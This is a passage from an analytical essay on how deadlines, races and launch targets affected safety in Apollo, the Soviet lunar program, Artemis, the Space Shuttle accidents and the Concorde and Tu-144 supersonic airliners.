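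At one point, about a thousand engineers from government and industry were working on the shaking. They tried helium on the engines at a California test site, where it made the shaking worse in four of the first six firings. They also tried it on a complete first stage in Huntsville, and the shaking stopped. Houston tested the spacecraft's structure until August 27 and found no need for major changes. Mueller later said he spent about four months that summer looking for every way the rocket could fail. When NASA put the Apollo 8 crew on the third Saturn V, the rocket had flown once well and once badly, and NASA had an explanation for each of the faults.

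Huntsville had also asked whether a crew could have endured the shaking on Apollo 6. If so, the next flight could have carried astronauts even if the problem had not been fixed. George Low, who managed the spacecraft program, said the shaking was intolerable. His refusal matters as much as the decision to fly, because he made it with only 20 months left before the deadline, and it meant that the fix had to work.

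Two flights alone could not have proved the Saturn V safe. If the rocket had a one-in-four chance of a serious failure on each flight, two in a row would still have gone well 56% of the time, compared with about 6% for ten in a row. NASA had stopped calculating the overall odds, so it based its confidence on ground tests and its belief that it understood what had broken.

The deadline also figured in other 1968 plans. After the first uncrewed lunar module flight in January, Phillips told the centers not to plan a second. During the flight, the guidance system had shut down the descent engine after four seconds because the fuel tank was only partly pressurized, and controllers had switched to a backup plan. Mueller still reported that the flight had met its main objectives, and a review board agreed in March that another was unnecessary. NASA's historians note that fewer flights improved the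 chance of landing on the Moon within the decade.

But a year later NASA turned down a shortcut. Mueller thought Apollo 10, the dress rehearsal in lunar orbit, should land, because he believed fewer flights meant less total risk. The lander assigned to the flight was too heavy, and the crew and mission managers argued they needed the practice. Apollo 10 flew as a rehearsal in May 1969, with seven months left before the deadline.

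### The Apollo 1 fire

Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire during a launch-pad rehearsal on January 27, 1967, about three and a half weeks before they were due to make the first crewed Apollo flight. They were sealed in the capsule for a "plugs-out" test, a simulated countdown on the spacecraft's own power, with no fuel in the rocket. The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure outside, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in oxygen at that pressure. An electrical arc probably started the fire, and the rising pressure held the inward-opening hatch shut.

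NASA's review board reported on April 5. It called the test conditions extremely hazardous and blamed the wiring, the leaking coolant, the amount of combustible material in the cabin and the lack of any plan for a fire. The organizations responsible had not identified the test as hazardous, so no fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by.

None of the board's eleven findings mentions the schedule or the deadline, but several describe hurried work. The contractor, North American Aviation, delivered the capsule without carrying out 113 significant engineering orders, and NASA and the company issued 623 more afterwards. Staff received 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure the evening before the test and four more pages the next morning. The board concluded that the revisions hadn't contributed to the accident but had come too late for the staff to learn the procedure properly.

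Most of the board's members worked for NASA, so the board might have preferred to write about wiring rather than the agency's schedule. NASA's *Chariots for Apollo* records that many reporters doubted the full story would ever come out. But the board criticized NASA's management in its eleventh finding, so it was willing to embarrass the agency.

According to NASA's *Moonport*, Congress looked beyond the mechanics of the fire, and senators learned that in late 1965 Mueller had asked Phillips to find out why North American's work was late and over budget. The team's notes, which became known as NASA's *Phillips Report*, were so critical that Webb was furious to discover them only after the fire. NASA's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* quotes the notes as expressing "little confidence" that the company would meet its commitments. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences reported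 these schedule, cost and performance problems in *NASA-Spacecraft Contractor Relations* (1968), but NASA testified that they had not led to the fire.

The schedule pressure on North American is well documented, but there is less evidence that it contributed to the deaths. The best reason to doubt that haste was the main cause is that NASA had settled on pure oxygen, the fatal choice, for its first crewed capsule, Mercury, before Kennedy's speech set the deadline. A single gas made the cabin lighter and simpler and avoided some dangers of mixing gases. Engineers had filled this Apollo capsule with high-pressure oxygen four times before without trouble.

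According to Time's *Locking the Fire Doors*, Seamans told Congress that NASA's alertness to fire "had been dulled" by earlier ground tests and six years of successful flights. Staff had tested the cabin materials in oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, the pressure in flight, but not at the more dangerous pressure of about 16 they used on the ground. An agency with no deadline could have made the same mistake. Frank Borman, who sat on the board, said he would have climbed into the capsule that day without concern.

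Haste may still have removed the chances to catch the mistake. With fewer late changes, somebody might have had time to ask why the cabin was full of nylon netting and Velcro, and engineers might have run a fire test in a full-size model before the rehearsal instead of after the crew's deaths. Nobody has found a document showing that a manager dropped such a test to save time.

After the fire, NASA stopped crewed flights for more than 20 months, which was more than half of the 35 months left before the end of 1969. The agency redesigned the capsule, added a quick-opening hatch and set up separate boards for flammability, materials and crew safety. Engineers burned mock-ups in several series of tests, completing 38 tests by early January 1968, and chose a launch-pad atmosphere of 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen. Apollo 7, the program's first crewed flight, launched in October 1968.

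Managers accepted some remaining fire risk in the Apollo 7 capsule. Part of its cabling could burn, and they decided to wrap one bundle and leave the rest, because replacing the cabling might damage other wiring. In later capsules, where the cables were easier to reach, workers took them out and wrapped them.

Apollo still met its deadline after the halt, partly because Webb had kept two years in reserve and partly because other work continued. Neither the Saturn V nor the lunar module had been ready in January 1967, and both made their first uncrewed flights during the 20-month halt. If the rest of Apollo had been waiting for the capsule, managers would have faced a harder choice between safety and the date, and we can't know from the record how they would have chosen.

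### The other side of the race

The Soviet program was in the same race but without Apollo's public promises. According to NASA, Soviet leaders approved a lunar landing program only in 1964, kept it secret and never gave it enough money. If a public goal with a date made space programs reckless, the Soviets should have been more careful than the Americans.

In October 1964, months before the Americans could fly two people at once, the Soviet Union launched three cosmonauts in Voskhod, a modified version of its one-man capsule. To fit them in, the designers left out spacesuits and ejection seats, and the crew had no way to escape a failure early in the launch. Engineers had tested the design in flight once, without a crew, a few days earlier. On Voskhod 2, in March 1965, Alexei Leonov made the first spacewalk, again just before the Americans. The hatch then failed to seal completely, and the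 life-support system kept adding oxygen until the cabin was at serious risk of fire.

The new Soyuz spacecraft flew with a crew for the first time in April 1967, three months after the Apollo fire. All three earlier tests without a crew had gone wrong. Soyuz 1 developed faults in orbit, its parachutes failed on the way down, and Vladimir Komarov was killed. The three failed tests are much better evidence of pressure than the popular story that Komarov knowingly flew to his death to spare his backup, Yuri Gagarin, which rests largely on what one former KGB officer said decades later. The Soviet program flew a man in a spacecraft that had never worked properly, which NASA did not do when it flew a crew after Apollo 6.

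The Soviets then stopped flying crews as well, for about 18 months, so both sides paused for at least that long in the middle of a close race. In late 1968, Soviet leaders also withheld permission for a crewed flight around the Moon that the cosmonauts had asked to make.

The N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, is the best comparison with the Saturn V because it also flew with all its stages live from its first launch. NASA built a stand that could fire the Saturn V's whole first stage at its full thrust of 7.5 million pounds before it flew. The Soviets built no such stand for the N1, whose first stage had 30 engines. They fired sample engines from each batch, so the first test of all 30 together was the first launch, in February 1969. All four N1 launches, the last in November 1972, failed before the first stage finished its burn.

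All-up flight testing succeeded in the United States and failed in the Soviet Union, and ground firing explains much of the difference. Soviet engineers gave up ground firing to save time and money. NASA had a fixed deadline but far more money, and it spent some of that money on ground firing. The N1 carried no crew, so its builders risked the program rather than cosmonauts' lives.

### Artemis and talk of a race with China

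Artemis, the current American program to return astronauts to the Moon, also has a rival in China, which plans to land its own astronauts by 2030. When Artemis II took four people around the Moon in April 2026, commentators cited competition with China, lunar ice, jobs in congressional districts or the urge to explore as reasons for the program. The Space Review found none of these reasons convincing and saw the flight mainly as an engineering test, without Apollo's political purpose.

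The riskiest decision before Artemis II concerned the heat shield. The uncrewed Artemis I capsule had returned in December 2022 with charred material missing from more than 100 places on its shield. NASA's engineers traced the damage to gas that built up inside the material and cracked it as the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose and came down again. In December 2024, NASA decided to keep the shield already fitted to the Artemis II capsule and change the return path. Critics, including former astronaut Charles Camarda, argued that the agency didn't understand the cracking well enough to put a crew behind that shield.

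NASA had also responded to faults on the uncrewed Apollo 6 with ground tests and analysis, then put a crew on the next rocket. But in 1968 it changed the parts that had failed, whereas in 2024 it kept the heat shield and changed how it would use it. A new shield would have meant a long delay. NASA still took time over the question, postponing the flight from September 2025 to April 2026 in the same announcement, and the crew came home safely. Bill Nelson, then the administrator, said the Moon landing would still come well ahead of China's. He was using the race to reassure people about a delay, which critics of race rhetoric would not expect.

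NASA then added a test before the landing. Until early 2026, Artemis III was to be the first landing, using a lander that no crew had ever tried. In February 2026 Jared Isaacman, Nelson's successor, changed it to a 2027 flight in Earth orbit, on which the crew would practice docking with one or both of the commercial landers. He moved the landing to Artemis IV, in 2028, and dropped plans for a more powerful upper stage so that crews would keep flying on much the same rocket.

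Isaacman justified these changes partly by growing competition from China and the need to move faster. President Trump had ordered a landing by 2028, so the program had a rival, a deadline and race framing, and it still added a rehearsal much like Apollo 9's in 1969. But the landers were also running late, and NASA could fly a test in Earth orbit in 2027 without waiting for a lander that could reach the Moon.

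## Risk estimates and launch targets: the Space Shuttle

Samuel Phillips refused to give odds for Apollo 8, but NASA did once calculate them for the Apollo program. According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, by NASA engineer Harry Jones, the analysis put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". NASA's administrator thought such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Jones blames that decision for the loss of two Space Shuttles and the fourteen people aboard them.

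The Shuttle is also a useful contrast with Apollo. Its managers worked under heavy schedule pressure, but their leaders had promoted the program as routine transport, not as a race.

### Why NASA stopped calculating

Probabilistic risk assessment means calculating the chance of an accident from the failure chances of the parts. In the simplest case, where every part has to work, you multiply together each part's chance of working, a rule called Lusser's law. A spacecraft with 1,000 such parts works about 90% of the time if each part works 99.99% of the time, but only about 5% of the time if each part works 99.7% of the time. An analyst who slightly underestimates the reliability of every part will therefore greatly underestimate the reliability of the spacecraft.

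According to Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, NASA lost interest in the method because cautious failure rates had produced a wrong answer. The flight record supports the view that the answer was wrong, since Apollo crews landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. If the true chance of success had been 5%, the chance of at least six landings in seven attempts would have been about one in ten million.

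An administrator could have dropped the numbers because he distrusted them, feared the public's reaction, or both. Jones takes the 5% figure and the remark about harm from an earlier work without reproducing the calculation, so it isn't clear which assumptions made the figure so low. He also thinks awareness of the danger, especially after the Apollo 1 fire, made engineers careful enough to beat the odds, in which case the estimate was useful even though it was wrong.

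If fear of public reaction did decide the matter, moonshot framing may have raised risk without making anyone rush. A program that depends on enthusiasm for one bold goal has a reason to avoid finding out, or at least writing down, how dangerous that goal is.

### Would a number have changed the design?

The Shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011. A winged orbiter carried the crew and cargo, and at launch it hung on the side of a large fuel tank between two solid-fuel boosters. Jones thinks that not calculating risk led NASA to leave out a launch abort system and a crew escape system, choose less reliable solid-fuel boosters, put the crew beside them, and accept a heat shield whose tiles were under greater stress.

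These choices mattered in both accidents. In 1986 hot gas escaped from one of Challenger's boosters and reached the fuel tank beside the crew. In 2003 a piece of foam from the tank broke a hole in Columbia's wing. Apollo crews sat on top of the rocket, away from both dangers, and had an escape system.

But NASA had strong reasons to choose this design whatever the calculations might have shown. Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, acknowledges that the choices reduced the Shuttle's cost and weight, and that NASA needed these reductions to win support. Congress was much less enthusiastic about the Shuttle than it had been about Apollo. James Fletcher, NASA's administrator, promised as many as sixty flights a year, with full cargo, so that the Shuttle would look cheaper than ordinary rockets. One of his subordinates recalled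 a feeling that saying the wrong thing could kill the program.

In 1973 four companies competed for the contract to build the Shuttle's boosters, and NASA's evaluators ranked Morton Thiokol last for design, development and verification. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA chose Thiokol because its price was lowest, after deciding that the technical problems the evaluators had criticized were easy to fix.

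NASA's response to an unwelcome risk estimate in the early 1980s is one test of Jones's argument. The agency needed the estimate because the Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a spacecraft carrying plutonium. Contractors found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but their NASA sponsor decided to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers said the change had no quantitative justification and put the figure at about 1 in 100. NASA's space center in Houston then did its own analysis and estimated the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

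Managers who overrode a risk estimate in the 1980s might well have overridden one in the 1970s too, although by the 1980s the Shuttle was already built and a high estimate was much harder to act on. Jones can also point out that NASA's newer capsule, designed after the agency brought risk assessment back, sits on top of the rocket and has a launch abort system. However, NASA didn't have to justify that capsule by launching satellites cheaply. Cost and payload explain the Shuttle's design better than the missing risk analysis does, though its absence probably made the danger easier to ignore.

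### One in 100,000 or one in 100

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential Rogers Commission, asked engineers and managers how likely a Shuttle flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, he wrote that the working engineers gave figures of roughly 1 in 100 and the managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' lowest figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

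Feynman started with the history of solid-fuel rockets. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Setting aside the early failures of new designs, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable. Special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but each Shuttle used two boosters, which doubled the chance of a failure.

NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the Shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

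He also pointed out that a vehicle with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure should fly repeatedly without trouble, while one with a much higher chance will show damage and near failures early. The Shuttle had shown plenty of both. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then was 22% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and 0.025% if it was 1 in 100,000. Jones reports that NASA's chief engineer still defended the lower figure after the accident.

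NASA then brought back probabilistic risk assessment. According to Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary*, NASA's official risk estimate was 1 in 145 per flight by the time Columbia was lost in 2003.

| Who made the estimate | What it covered | Chance per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, for the Galileo launch | Booster failure | About 1 in 40 |
| Air Force reviewers | Booster failure | About 1 in 100 |
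| NASA managers before Challenger | Loss of a Shuttle | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers before Challenger | Loss of a Shuttle | About 1 in 100 |
| NASA at the time of Columbia | Loss of a Shuttle | 1 in 145 |
| Actual flights, 1981–2011 | Loss of a Shuttle | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 |

Feynman thought NASA's managers had either exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming or sincerely believed their own estimate.

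He also showed how engineering standards had slipped. The original rule for the main engines seems to have been that two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice the operating time NASA wanted to certify. Engineers then found cracks in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit for all such blades, even though a blade had already cracked by then. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. Some people then argued that a crack was only a maintenance problem and that a blade hadn't failed until it broke.

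Feynman blamed the launch schedule for such changes. Engineers couldn't meet the original criteria fast enough, so people altered them, often with arguments that sounded logical.

Launch schedules eroded standards less in the Shuttle's flight software, where an independent group had the job of finding faults. The group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. The software teams worked for the same agency with the same launch targets, yet Feynman found no sign that their standards had slipped. However, managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money.

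### A vehicle sold on its flight rate

NASA had promised that the Shuttle would make spaceflight "routine and economical". Its operating costs were largely fixed, so each flight would be cheap only if the Shuttle flew often. On July 4, 1982, the day the fourth and last test mission landed, President Reagan announced that the program's first priority was to become "fully operational" and provide routine access to space.

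GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *Space Shuttle* (1991) that NASA first planned up to 60 launches a year, and describes how far the plans later shrank. The other figures come from the Rogers Commission's records.

| Plan or result | Flights a year |
|---|---|
| Original plan | Up to 60 |
| 1985 projection for 1990 | 24 |
| Schedule for 1986 | 15 |
| Flown in 1981 | 2 |
| Flown in 1982 | 3 |
| Flown in 1983 | 4 |
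| Flown in 1984 | 5 |
| Flown in 1985 | 9 |
| NASA's maximum projection by 1991 | 10 |

The Commission concluded that nine flights in 1985 had already strained the program and that NASA probably couldn't have managed 15 in 1986. NASA had delivered only 65% of the spare parts it needed. Workers took 45 parts from other orbiters to get Challenger ready, and each removal risked damage. In some departments at the launch site, overtime reached 28%, and many contract workers worked 72 hours a week or more. On January 6, 1986, a launch team lost liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned liftoff, and investigators named fatigue as a major cause.

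Budget cuts made this worse. Managers in Houston needed $285.3 million for the orbiters' spare parts and logistics, but NASA cut $83.3 million of that while raising the launch target.

The schedule also left less time to learn from each flight. NASA held the main readiness review for Challenger on January 15, while the previous mission, 61-C, was still in orbit. Inspectors found damage to a rubber seal in one of that mission's boosters, but they finished on January 19, too late for the review. After the accident, NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reprinted the Commission's view that reliance on the Shuttle had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

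The Commission partly blamed a belief, left over from Apollo, that NASA could do anything. The agency kept accepting exciting extra work, such as retrieving two stranded satellites, that took staff away from routine preparation. Apollo may have added to the risk long after it ended by making NASA reluctant to turn work down.

### The seals

Each booster came in segments that workers stacked at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. When the booster ignited, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap within a fraction of a second, and the second ring was a backup.

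A 1977 test showed that pressure bent the joint open, when the designers had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, objected in writing. They warned in a January 1978 memo that a leak could cause "catastrophic failure", and in another a year later called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". NASA and Thiokol later fitted larger rings and thicker shims but did not change the basic joint. The engineers had no probability estimate, but their superiors went ahead despite the test results and strongly worded warnings. This is further reason to doubt that a risk calculation alone would have stopped them.

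Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981. In December 1982, Marshall formally accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup once the joint had opened, which meant that a single failure could kill the crew. Headquarters waived the backup requirement in March 1983, a few days before the next launch. Damage became more common in 1984, and Thiokol calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inch of a ring. A ring missing 0.095 inch had held in a laboratory test, so managers judged the damage acceptable.

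Feynman rejected this use of "safety margin". If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under normal load, he argued, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. The designers did not expect any crack, so a crack means that they don't understand the bridge.

In July 1985, after a second ring was damaged in a different joint, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for the January 1986 launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

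### The night of January 27, 1986

High winds stopped Challenger's launch on January 27, and NASA rescheduled it for the next morning. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. At about 2:30 p.m. Florida time on the 27th, Thiokol engineers in Utah met to discuss the cold. The coldest booster seals on any earlier launch had been at 53°F, in January 1985, and on that flight soot had blown past the first O-ring in two joints.

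Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, thought that cold rubber would harden and move too slowly to fill the gap. He later compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

At 8:45 that evening, engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida began a long conference call. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching with the seals below 53°F. According to sworn testimony to the Commission, George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the reasoning but would not launch over the contractor's objection, and Mulloy questioned the data because a flight at 75°F had also shown soot past a ring. Others remembered Mulloy asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He testified that he may have used some of those words, to make the point that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after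 24 successful flights without it.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without the engineers. At about 11 o'clock, Thiokol said the data were inconclusive and recommended launching.

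Lund later explained that Thiokol usually had to prove to Marshall that a booster was ready, but that night its engineers had tried, unsuccessfully, to prove that the seal would fail.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay. He told the NASA managers that he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. About half an hour after the reversal, Mulloy and his superior called Arnold Aldrich, who managed the Shuttle program, to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. They didn't mention the seals, because Mulloy thought the decision belonged at his own level and that he had settled it.

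Early the next morning an ice crew measured about 8°F on the surface of the right-hand booster. No launch rule covered that temperature, so they didn't report it. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 with its joints at about 31°F. A seal in the right-hand booster failed, and the Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight.

### What the earlier flights could have told them

The people on the call argued mostly about the seven flights with seal damage in the joints between segments, which had flown at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Commission later plotted them together with the undamaged flights, a link to temperature appeared. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes that the statistician Edward Tufte thought a full presentation of the data would probably have changed the decision.

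NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. Four of those flights had flown with joints colder than 65°F, and all four had heat damage in those joints, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

All four cold flights came after Marshall and Thiokol began testing the joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which seems to have made holes in the protective putty, so temperature wasn't the only thing that had changed. Among the 15 flights tested at that pressure, all four cold ones had damage, as did 2 of the 11 warmer ones. The same calculation for these flights gives about 1 in 90, which is still strong evidence that cold mattered.

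None of the seven damaged flights had leaked badly enough to destroy the vehicle, but that record is only partly reassuring. If damage led to disaster 35% of the time, all seven would still survive in about one case out of twenty. So if damage was nearly certain at 31°F, the record couldn't rule out a chance of disaster as high as about one in three. For a flight at 66°F or above, where damage was much rarer, the corresponding upper limit is about 5%. Someone could have calculated these limits by hand that night, though they are crude, because cold might also have made any damage more serious and 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any earlier shuttle launch.

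### Pressure, habit or politics

The Commission attributed the accident mainly to managers who pressed too hard and kept bad news to themselves. It found that Thiokol reversed its advice "at the urging of Marshall", against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It thought Marshall tended to deal with serious problems internally instead of reporting them. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

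The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed. *NASA Cultures* describes what she calls the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a repeated departure from the design as normal. No specification allowed hot gas to reach the O-rings. But after the first damage, engineers investigated, calculated a safety margin and decided that the damage was acceptable, and the next decision took that judgment as its starting point. Damage often failed to reappear on the following flight, so people thought they had fixed the problem. Eventually it was so common that it seemed to be how the booster worked. Vaughan concluded that the trouble was that the managers had followed NASA's rules.

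Several details of the final day support Vaughan. NASA had just postponed the launch because of wind, a risk that everyone recognized, so its managers weren't determined to launch regardless of the danger. Hardy had said he would respect a refusal. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with flying damaged seals at normal temperatures. Mulloy still defended his reasoning under oath, as he would if he had believed it, though he might also have been protecting himself.

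But Vaughan's explanation doesn't rule out schedule pressure, and she doesn't claim it does. A delay until the afternoon would have done NASA little harm, but a rule against launching below 53°F could have held up flight after flight every winter, and NASA had 15 flights scheduled that year. Mulloy's remark about April was about the rule. Years of accepting damage made the rule look unnecessary, and the launch target made it disruptive. With a target of five flights a year, Marshall would have had much less reason to demand proof.

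There is hardly any evidence for the remaining explanation, that the White House wanted Challenger in orbit for Reagan's State of the Union address that evening. Everyone with a key role in the launch swore there had been no outside pressure. Such denials are weak evidence by themselves, for the same reason as Thomas Paine's denial about Apollo 8. But the Commission also checked the story's main claim, that the president would speak to the crew live during the address. The official who planned the crew's time listed three broadcasts, none connected with the speech, and NASA didn't schedule any such event in the first 48 hours of a flight.

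### "Routine" and "race"

The Commission's long account of pressure on the program covers customers, staff, spare parts and NASA's own promises, but not beating another country. The Shuttle did compete with ordinary rockets that could launch the same satellites, but the program's leaders responded by describing it as dependable transport.

Calling the Shuttle routine could do more harm to safety than calling the program a race, because it implies that the dangerous part is over. Someone who talks about a race usually admits that people are taking chances to win it, and Apollo's managers wrote down the dangers of Apollo 8 at length. In September 1983, NASA's administrator, James Beggs, argued that the agency was ready to start on a space station because the Shuttle was "now operational."

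The word also affected decisions. The Commission found that NASA had cut its safety staff partly because it thought "routine" flights would need less checking. NASA began to carry passengers who weren't professional astronauts, including a senator, a congressman and, on Challenger, the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe. Feynman thought the most serious result of the managers' false confidence was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner.

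Vaughan points out that Congress and the White House had left NASA short of money, and that the Commission treated the safety cuts as the agency's own choice. This is the main reason for caution about blaming the cuts on the word "routine". NASA might have cut the staff anyway and used the word as an excuse, much as a laboratory might use talk of a race. Still, the evidence that the word mattered is better than the evidence for race talk in Apollo, where nobody has found a manager who cited the race as a reason for dropping a check.

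### Columbia and the space station

After Challenger, NASA's leaders began saying repeatedly in public that the Shuttle was experimental and always would be, and that safety would come before schedule. They also had a more realistic risk estimate and planned far fewer flights. If rhetoric, risk estimates and launch targets had been the main problem, these changes should have helped a great deal.

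Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the orbiter since the first flight. NASA had expected some damage to the heat shield and budgeted for replacing tiles, so its engineers treated foam as a maintenance problem from the beginning. Nobody wrote worried memos about it like those Marshall's engineers had written about the seals.

In January 2003 a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted satellite pictures of the damage, and they had up to 16 days before the crew came home. Controllers would have had to turn the orbiter for the pictures, which would have lengthened the mission and probably delayed an important later launch. The manager in charge, who was responsible for both safety and the schedule, believed from past flights that foam was harmless and concentrated on the later launch. Other managers told the engineers that their request hadn't gone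 through the proper channels. As in 1986, the engineers had to prove that there was danger, this time without the pictures that might have proved it. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members.

The Shuttle's schedule came from the International Space Station, which it had to help build. Vaughan says politicians outside NASA imposed this goal, and that it revived the old concern with launch dates. A race didn't cause this, since Russia was by then a partner in the station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in a passage that Jones quotes, named schedule pressure and the treatment of the Shuttle as "operational rather than developmental" among the causes. Vaughan worked for the board and wrote most of its chapter on the history of the two accidents, so the board's agreement with her isn't independent support.

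At an estimated risk of 1 in 145 per flight, NASA had a better than even chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 113 flights, and it had accepted that risk. The estimate didn't help the managers either, because an average for all flights couldn't show what one piece of foam had done to one wing. They needed pictures for that, and getting them would have put the station's schedule at risk.

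## Outside approval: supersonic airliners and Covid-19 vaccines

NASA set the Shuttle's launch schedule and also decided whether each flight was safe enough to go, with no need for outside approval. Makers of airliners and vaccines usually cannot legally put a new product on the market until a government regulator approves it. If the regulator keeps to its standards, managers in a hurry gain nothing by skipping a required test, so k in the two-developer model is zero for such tests. Managers can still hurry, but only by spending more money or starting work they may later throw away.

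### Three programs in the same race

In March 1959 a committee of British government and industry engineers recommended building an airliner that would cross the Atlantic at about twice the speed of sound. The committee's chairman, Morien Morgan, warned in his covering letter, reprinted in Owen's *Concorde* (2002), that if Britain didn't start fairly soon it would never regain a competitive position. Three years later R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, put a joint project with France to the Cabinet. He wrote that staying out while the Americans went ahead could mean leaving the large-airliner business, and that the Russians too "may be in the race".

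Butler's committee doubted that the aircraft would ever pay for itself. Peter Baldwin, a Cabinet official at the time, recalled in 1998 that Butler told his colleagues he thought they would go ahead and regret it. As Baldwin remembered it, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan settled the matter by saying he wouldn't let President de Gaulle of France build the aircraft alone. The two governments signed an agreement on November 29, 1962.

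The Soviet government ordered a similar aircraft, the Tu-144, the next year. In June 1963 President Kennedy called for an American airliner better than any being built abroad, and his government offered to pay 75% of the development cost. Boeing won the competition with the 2707, a larger and faster design than Concorde. President Nixon continued the argument in 1969, saying that supersonic airliners were coming anyway and the question was whether people would fly in American ones.

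| | Concorde | Tu-144 | Boeing 2707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | March 1969 | December 1968 | Never flew |
| First passenger service | January 1976 | November 1977 | None |
| Last passenger service | October 2003 | June 1978 | None |
| Fatal accidents | 2000 (113 deaths) | 1973 (14 deaths), 1978 (2 deaths) | None |
| Aircraft built | 20, including prototypes | 16 | None |

The race affected how people worked. Owen writes that the American program was a "pacing factor" for Concorde until the program ended in 1971, and some of Concorde's own staff later complained that the need to stay ahead of the Americans had led to hasty decisions. They also blamed simplistic estimates and a failure to see how complex the aircraft would be. Owen gives no example of a dropped safety test, and Concorde's builders tested far more than was usual.

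### What the regulators got from Concorde's builders

Concorde flew about 5,500 hours of tests and trial services before and around its certification, while the Boeing 747 needed fewer than 1,500. More than 400 of those hours went into the controls for the engines' air intakes. Air has to slow from twice the speed of sound to about a third of it before it reaches the engine. If it arrives unevenly, the engine "surges" and throws the air back out of the front. A surge broke part of the intake on one prototype. Engineers at Farnborough in England also put a complete airframe through simulated flights, repeatedly heating, cooling and loading it to look for metal fatigue.

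The test hours make the builders look more cautious than they were, though. Brian Trubshaw, the chief British test pilot, said that the companies learned early that the prototypes were not commercially viable. They made the production aircraft bigger and changed it in stages, so his team had to repeat much of the testing several times. Haste may have added to the hours, if the companies built the prototypes before they had settled what the airlines needed.

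Trubshaw's story about the visor is better evidence of what an outside regulator can do. The prototype had a metal visor that covered the windscreen in fast flight and left the pilots a small peephole. This met the rules written for supersonic airliners. Then an official of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Trubshaw over a whisky and soda that the United States would never certify such an aircraft, because the airline pilots' association would not accept it. Trubshaw recalled that a transparent visor then became possible "almost overnight".

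The FAA was also sponsoring the American rival, so its officials were hardly neutral. Its review was still useful because Concorde's builders wanted American customers and couldn't overrule the FAA, and the change it asked for was sensible. If the decision had been theirs alone, the builders would presumably have kept the metal visor, as they had intended.

Concorde's long development may have lost its builders sales. By 1967 sixteen airlines had reserved 74 delivery positions. Derek John, who marketed the aircraft for its British manufacturer, remembered telling airlines in 1970 to expect certification in 1971 or 1972, and then giving them a later date every six months. Pan American and TWA dropped out in January 1973, and the rest soon followed. John thought the company could have sold 50 or 60 aircraft if it had been on time. His colleague Peter Champion thought nobody would have bought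 Concorde under the economic conditions of the day. The reservations had cost the airlines little, and the head of the company called them "phoney orders".

British Overseas Airways Corporation, the state airline that would have to fly Concorde, told ministers in 1962 that it cared about having the best plane, not about being first with a new one. Left to its own judgment, it would have waited to see which design won. Buyers who can wait also discourage haste, although they mostly protect their own money.

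### The aircraft that flew first

The Tu-144 first flew on December 31, 1968, two months before Concorde. On June 3, 1973, the second production aircraft crashed during a display at the Paris Air Show, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. In May 1978 a newer version caught fire on a test flight after a fuel leak, and two of its crew died in the crash landing. The Soviet airline, Aeroflot, stopped carrying passengers in the Tu-144 the following month, after about seven months of service.

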